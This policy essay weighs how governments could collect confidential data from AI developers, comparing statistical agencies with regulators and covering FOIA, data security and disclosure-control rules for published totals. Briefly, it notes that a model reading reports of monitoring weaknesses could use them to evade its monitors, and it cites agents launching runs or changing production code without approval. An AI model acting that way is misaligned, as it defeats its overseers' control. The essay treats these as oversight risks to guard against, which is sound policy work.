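An inspector who finds a false answer in a company's return needs to be able to use the return against the company. This is usually illegal if a statistical agency collected the return. Statistical agencies promise firms that nobody will use their answers against them, which makes it safer for firms to admit awkward facts. Regulators collect answers to act on them, so firms have reason to word their answers carefully.

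### What a statistical agency promises

In the United States, Title 13 protects answers given to the Census Bureau. Other statistical agencies rely on the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). According to SafeOCS, an offshore oil and gas reporting programme that operates under CIPSEA, an official who releases identifiable data commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The Act also protects the data from subpoenas and other government agencies, and allows only statistical uses.

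A developer could therefore tell such an agency, without risk, that a model used only by its own staff had passed the company's danger threshold for hacking. As under Title 13, the government's testers would never learn of the report.

### Whether pledges change answers

The evidence that confidentiality pledges make people more willing to answer is weak. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a review of experiments, found that stronger assurances improved response only slightly, and only when the questions were sensitive. Dillman, Singer and Clark mailed census forms to 30,000 households and found no significant difference in return rates between two confidentiality assurances. Telling people the form was compulsory did raise the return rate, even when only the envelope mentioned it.

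Many people may barely read a survey's confidentiality pledge. When American agencies revised theirs to mention cybersecurity screening, the Census Bureau tracked the eyes of 30 volunteers and the Bureau of Labor Statistics timed 1,067 people online. Participants did not spend more time on the new wording (Edgar 2017, *Do They Read It?*).

Households are a poor guide to how AI developers will respond to a confidentiality pledge, because a developer's lawyers will read every word of it. *Confidentiality Perceptions and Response*, by Greenia, Jensen and Lane, reports a survey of American businesses from around 2001. About 38% were very or extremely concerned about giving data to regulators, and 29% about giving it to statistical agencies. Among firms with at least 500 employees, the gap was smaller (32% and 28%). One reason for the small gap may be that 70% of all respondents believed any federal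 agency could see their data whenever it wanted, which the law forbids.

In the survey reported in *Business Perceptions of Confidentiality*, by Greenia, Jensen and Lane, businesses that believed statistical agencies kept data confidential were about 20 percentage points less likely to worry about giving those agencies data. But they were also 24 points less likely to worry about regulators, who had made no such promise, so the belief probably reflects a general trust in government more than the effect of a pledge. The survey is weak evidence because only 509 of the 5,000 businesses replied. Greenia, Jensen and Lane had first hoped to question the 200 largest American corporations, but gave up after 15 phone calls produced no volunteers.

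Dillman and colleagues measured how many forms were returned, and Greenia and colleagues asked about concerns, so neither study shows whether a confidentiality pledge makes answers more accurate. An agency would be unwise to give up enforcement in the hope of more candid answers, because nobody has measured that effect.

### Combining the two

The offshore programme's regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, requires operators to report failures of the equipment that keeps wells under control. Operators file these reports with the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, an independent agency in a different department, which cannot show the regulator any company's report. The regulator still learns which parts fail and how often, and can share this with every operator.

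Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing* reports that 18 of 25 active operators reported a total of 1,129 component failures in 2017. The other seven may have had no failures or ignored the rule. The regulator could not open individual reports to investigate.

This design suits a problem that many companies share, such as a valve that tends to stick. It suits AI developers less well, because officials usually need to know which company has the dangerous model. Congress could let regulators see certain answers, but developers would then treat those questions as if a regulator had asked them.

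Two separate forms would work better. The regulator's form would contain everything that might lead to a test, a safeguard or an inspection. A statistical agency would ask the questions whose answers an inspector could seldom prove false, such as how much faster staff feel they work with AI, or when the chief scientist expects agents to run whole projects. The regulator would therefore lose little by never seeing those answers. The statistical form should be short, because the regulator could not compare the answers on it with those on its own form.

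For the regulator's form, ARI's rule that no developer faces a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone is the best available substitute for a statistical pledge. It promises much less, because under ARI's plan a filing can still lead to an examination, stricter reporting duties or a finding that the developer broke its own safety framework. That seems right, since otherwise a company could escape punishment for ignoring its framework by reporting that it had done so. But a developer that expects an honest answer to delay its next model by a month still has a reason to distort it, so the penalties for lying have to outweigh the benefit of avoiding the delay.

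### Requests for the filings

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including competitors and journalists, request federal records. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) cites the act's exemption 3, which covers records that another statute protects, and exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

Exemption 3 gives stronger protection if the statute it relies on is clear, because the agency does not have to show that each figure is commercially sensitive. CIPSEA qualifies, but a regulator can't use it for filings it means to act on. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act has a secrecy clause that bars officials from disclosing information when the company has requested confidentiality, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. A new survey law should include a similar clause, but should not let one person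 decide when the exception applies.

Neither exemption allows an agency to withhold records from Congress, and neither prevents leaks. Section 705 punishes an official who leaks information collected under it with at most a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, far less than CIPSEA does. The regulator's file on AI developers would be worth more to a thief than most statistical records, so the penalty for leaking it should be at least as high as CIPSEA's.

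### A file worth stealing

A compulsory survey would put every leading developer's training plans in one place, so a spy could steal them all by breaking into one organization instead of about six companies.

A breach at a regulator can expose firms' information and lead firms to share less with the regulator. In June 2023, hackers broke into the email system of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* reports that they gained access to more than 150,000 emails, some with highly sensitive details of banks' finances. In April 2025, after the breach became public, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025).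 Banking Dive reported that the agency was still working out what the hackers had seen.

The OCC's hackers were reading messages for more than a year, so an agency can reduce the damage by holding less. It should never receive filings by email, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Charnock and colleagues recommend the encrypted transfers and secure document systems that auditors already use. The most dangerous material can stay at the company, where inspectors can read it:

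| Information | Who holds it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly totals, such as chip-hours and spending | The agency | Permanently, but offline after a year |
| Dates and sizes of planned training runs | The agency, offline | Until the company releases or abandons the model |
| Unredacted outside assessments | The agency, offline | Until a newer one replaces them |
| Job logs and code | The company | Several years, for inspectors |
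| Details of weaknesses in monitoring | The company | Until inspectors confirm the repair |

If six developers file every quarter and the agency keeps three years of returns on connected computers, a thief could steal 72 returns. Moving returns offline after a year would cut that to 24. Replacing company names with codes would add little protection, because anyone who follows the industry could recognise the largest developer by its chip-hours.

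It is uncertain how quickly old figures become less sensitive, but Greenia and colleagues suggest that some business data may need much less protection after one to five years. A developer's split of compute in 2024 probably matters little to a competitor now, but a report of a weakness in its monitoring remains dangerous until someone fixes the weakness. A model that could read the report might also use it to evade its monitors. Charnock and colleagues warn of this risk for disclosures of safeguards generally.

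The agency should also limit access to a few named officials and record every time one opens a return.

### When a total gives a company away

ARI wants the government to publish an annual report that combines the developers' figures. But with so few companies, a total can reveal what one of them reported.

The usual test is the p-percent rule, which Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, explain for Europe's statistical offices. Let *X* be the total, *x*₁ the largest firm's figure and *x*₂ the second largest. The total is unsafe to publish if

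*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

which means that what remains after removing the two largest firms is less than *p*% of the largest.

The rule focuses on the second-largest firm because that firm can make the best guess about the largest. Subtracting its own figure from the total leaves the largest firm's figure plus whatever the smaller firms contributed, so the guess is almost exact when the smaller firms contributed almost nothing.

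Suppose *p* is 15 and three developers used 60, 35 and 5 million chip-hours. Without the two largest, 5 million remain, which is less than 15% of the largest developer's 60 million (9 million). The agency must therefore withhold the total of 100 million. Otherwise the second developer could subtract its own 35 million and work out that the largest used at most 65 million, which is about 8% above the true figure.

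If the three developers had used 50, 30 and 20 million, 20 million would remain after subtracting the two largest figures, well above 15% of 50 million (7.5 million). The second-largest developer's guess at the largest figure would be 70 million, 40% too high, so the agency could publish the total. With only two developers, nothing would remain, so no total would be safe to publish.

A simpler rule, such as withholding a total when one firm accounts for more than 90% of it, misses this problem. *Magnitude tabular data*, the handbook's chapter on such totals, gives the example of firms with 50,000 and 49,000 out of 100,000. Both are well below 90%, yet the second firm can estimate the first's figure to within 2%. The chapter also warns that a company may give inaccurate answers to the next compulsory survey if a competitor could work out its figure.

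The agency can announce that it uses the p-percent rule, but it should keep its value of *p* secret. *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of American federal guidance, shows why. Suppose an agency withholds a figure, and readers can work out from the rest of the table that it lies between 80 and 120. If they also know that the agency protects its figures by exactly 20%, they can tell that the true value is 100.

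### What competitors already know

The p-percent rule assumes that a firm can estimate a competitor's figure only to within 100%. That is too optimistic for AI developers, since analysts track chip sales and data centres. The American guidance describes a stricter version, the pq rule, which assumes that competitors can already estimate each other's figures to within *q*%. A total is unsafe to publish if *q*% of the smaller firms' combined contribution is less than *p*% of the largest firm's.

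If competitors can already estimate each other's use to within 20%, the total for the developers with 50, 30 and 20 million is no longer safe to publish. The second developer would know that the smallest had used between 16 and 24 million, and could work out from the total that the largest had used between 46 and 54 million. That estimate is within 4 million of the true figure, and the rule requires a margin of at least 7.5 million.

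The six developers in the first section's example used 100, 80, 60, 30, 20 and 10 million chip-hours on internal work. The four smallest together used 120 million. Because 20% of that is 24 million, which is above the required 15 million, the agency could publish the total of 300 million even under the stricter rule.

A total for one kind of work is often less safe to publish. If agents launched runs without approval for 40, 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0 million chip-hours at the six companies, the total without the two largest companies would be only 4 million. Even the ordinary p-percent rule requires 6 million, so the agency would have to withhold the total. It would therefore publish the least about automation when one company was far ahead of the rest, which is when the public would most want to know.

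A reader can sometimes recover a withheld figure by subtraction. If the agency published total compute of 300 million chip-hours, with 180 million for training and 90 million for customers, anyone could work out that the withheld category was 30 million, so the agency would have to withhold a second category as well. Similarly, if a seventh company joined the survey in a quarter when the others barely changed, the rise in the total would reveal the newcomer's figure.

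A cloud company that rents chips to several developers knows roughly how much each one uses, so it could also subtract their use from a published total to estimate what the remaining developers use. The agency should rerun the test as if the developers renting from the same company had pooled their figures.

### Ranges, delays and counts

An agency that cannot publish an exact total can publish a range. With fixed bands of 40 to 80 million, 80 to 160 million and so on, it would report the unsafe total of 100 million as "80 to 160 million". The developer with 35 million could then conclude only that the largest had used at most 125 million. The agency must choose the bands in advance, because if it centred each range on the true total, readers could find the total by taking the midpoint.

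Ranges that allow for a missing answer can also reveal a company's information. In the earlier example, one developer refused to answer, and research took between 45% and 70% of the industry's compute. The width of that range would reveal that the missing company held 25% of the compute. The agency could obscure this by rounding the range outwards, to 40% and 75%.

Delaying publication protects firms' plans well. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators early how an internal model relates to the public ones, and telling the public after a short delay. Delay is much worse for information about the pace of AI progress. METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months, so a figure published a year late could describe models with an eighth of the current horizon.

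Publishing a count of companies can reveal how each one answered. If the agency announced that all six developers had let agents change production code without approval, it would have published every company's answer. If it announced that five had, the sixth would know what each of its competitors had said. The agency should give an exact count only when at least two companies gave each answer, and otherwise say "most" or "few". Even then, readers who already know some of the answers may work out the rest.

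Chan and colleagues rate how sensitive each of their measures is, which helps in deciding what to publish. They consider the distribution of compute highly sensitive, the capital share of research spending moderately sensitive, and staff estimates of productivity hardly sensitive. They also suggest that confidential reports to governments could take the form of industry-wide aggregates. Aggregates alone would not be enough for oversight, because an official could not tell from them which company to inspect.

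The agency can sometimes ask the largest developer for permission to publish results that would let others work out its figure. If the developer agrees, the agency needs to protect only the remaining companies, and it can run the test again for them. OpenAI might well agree, since it already publishes how much its agents work and what they cost.
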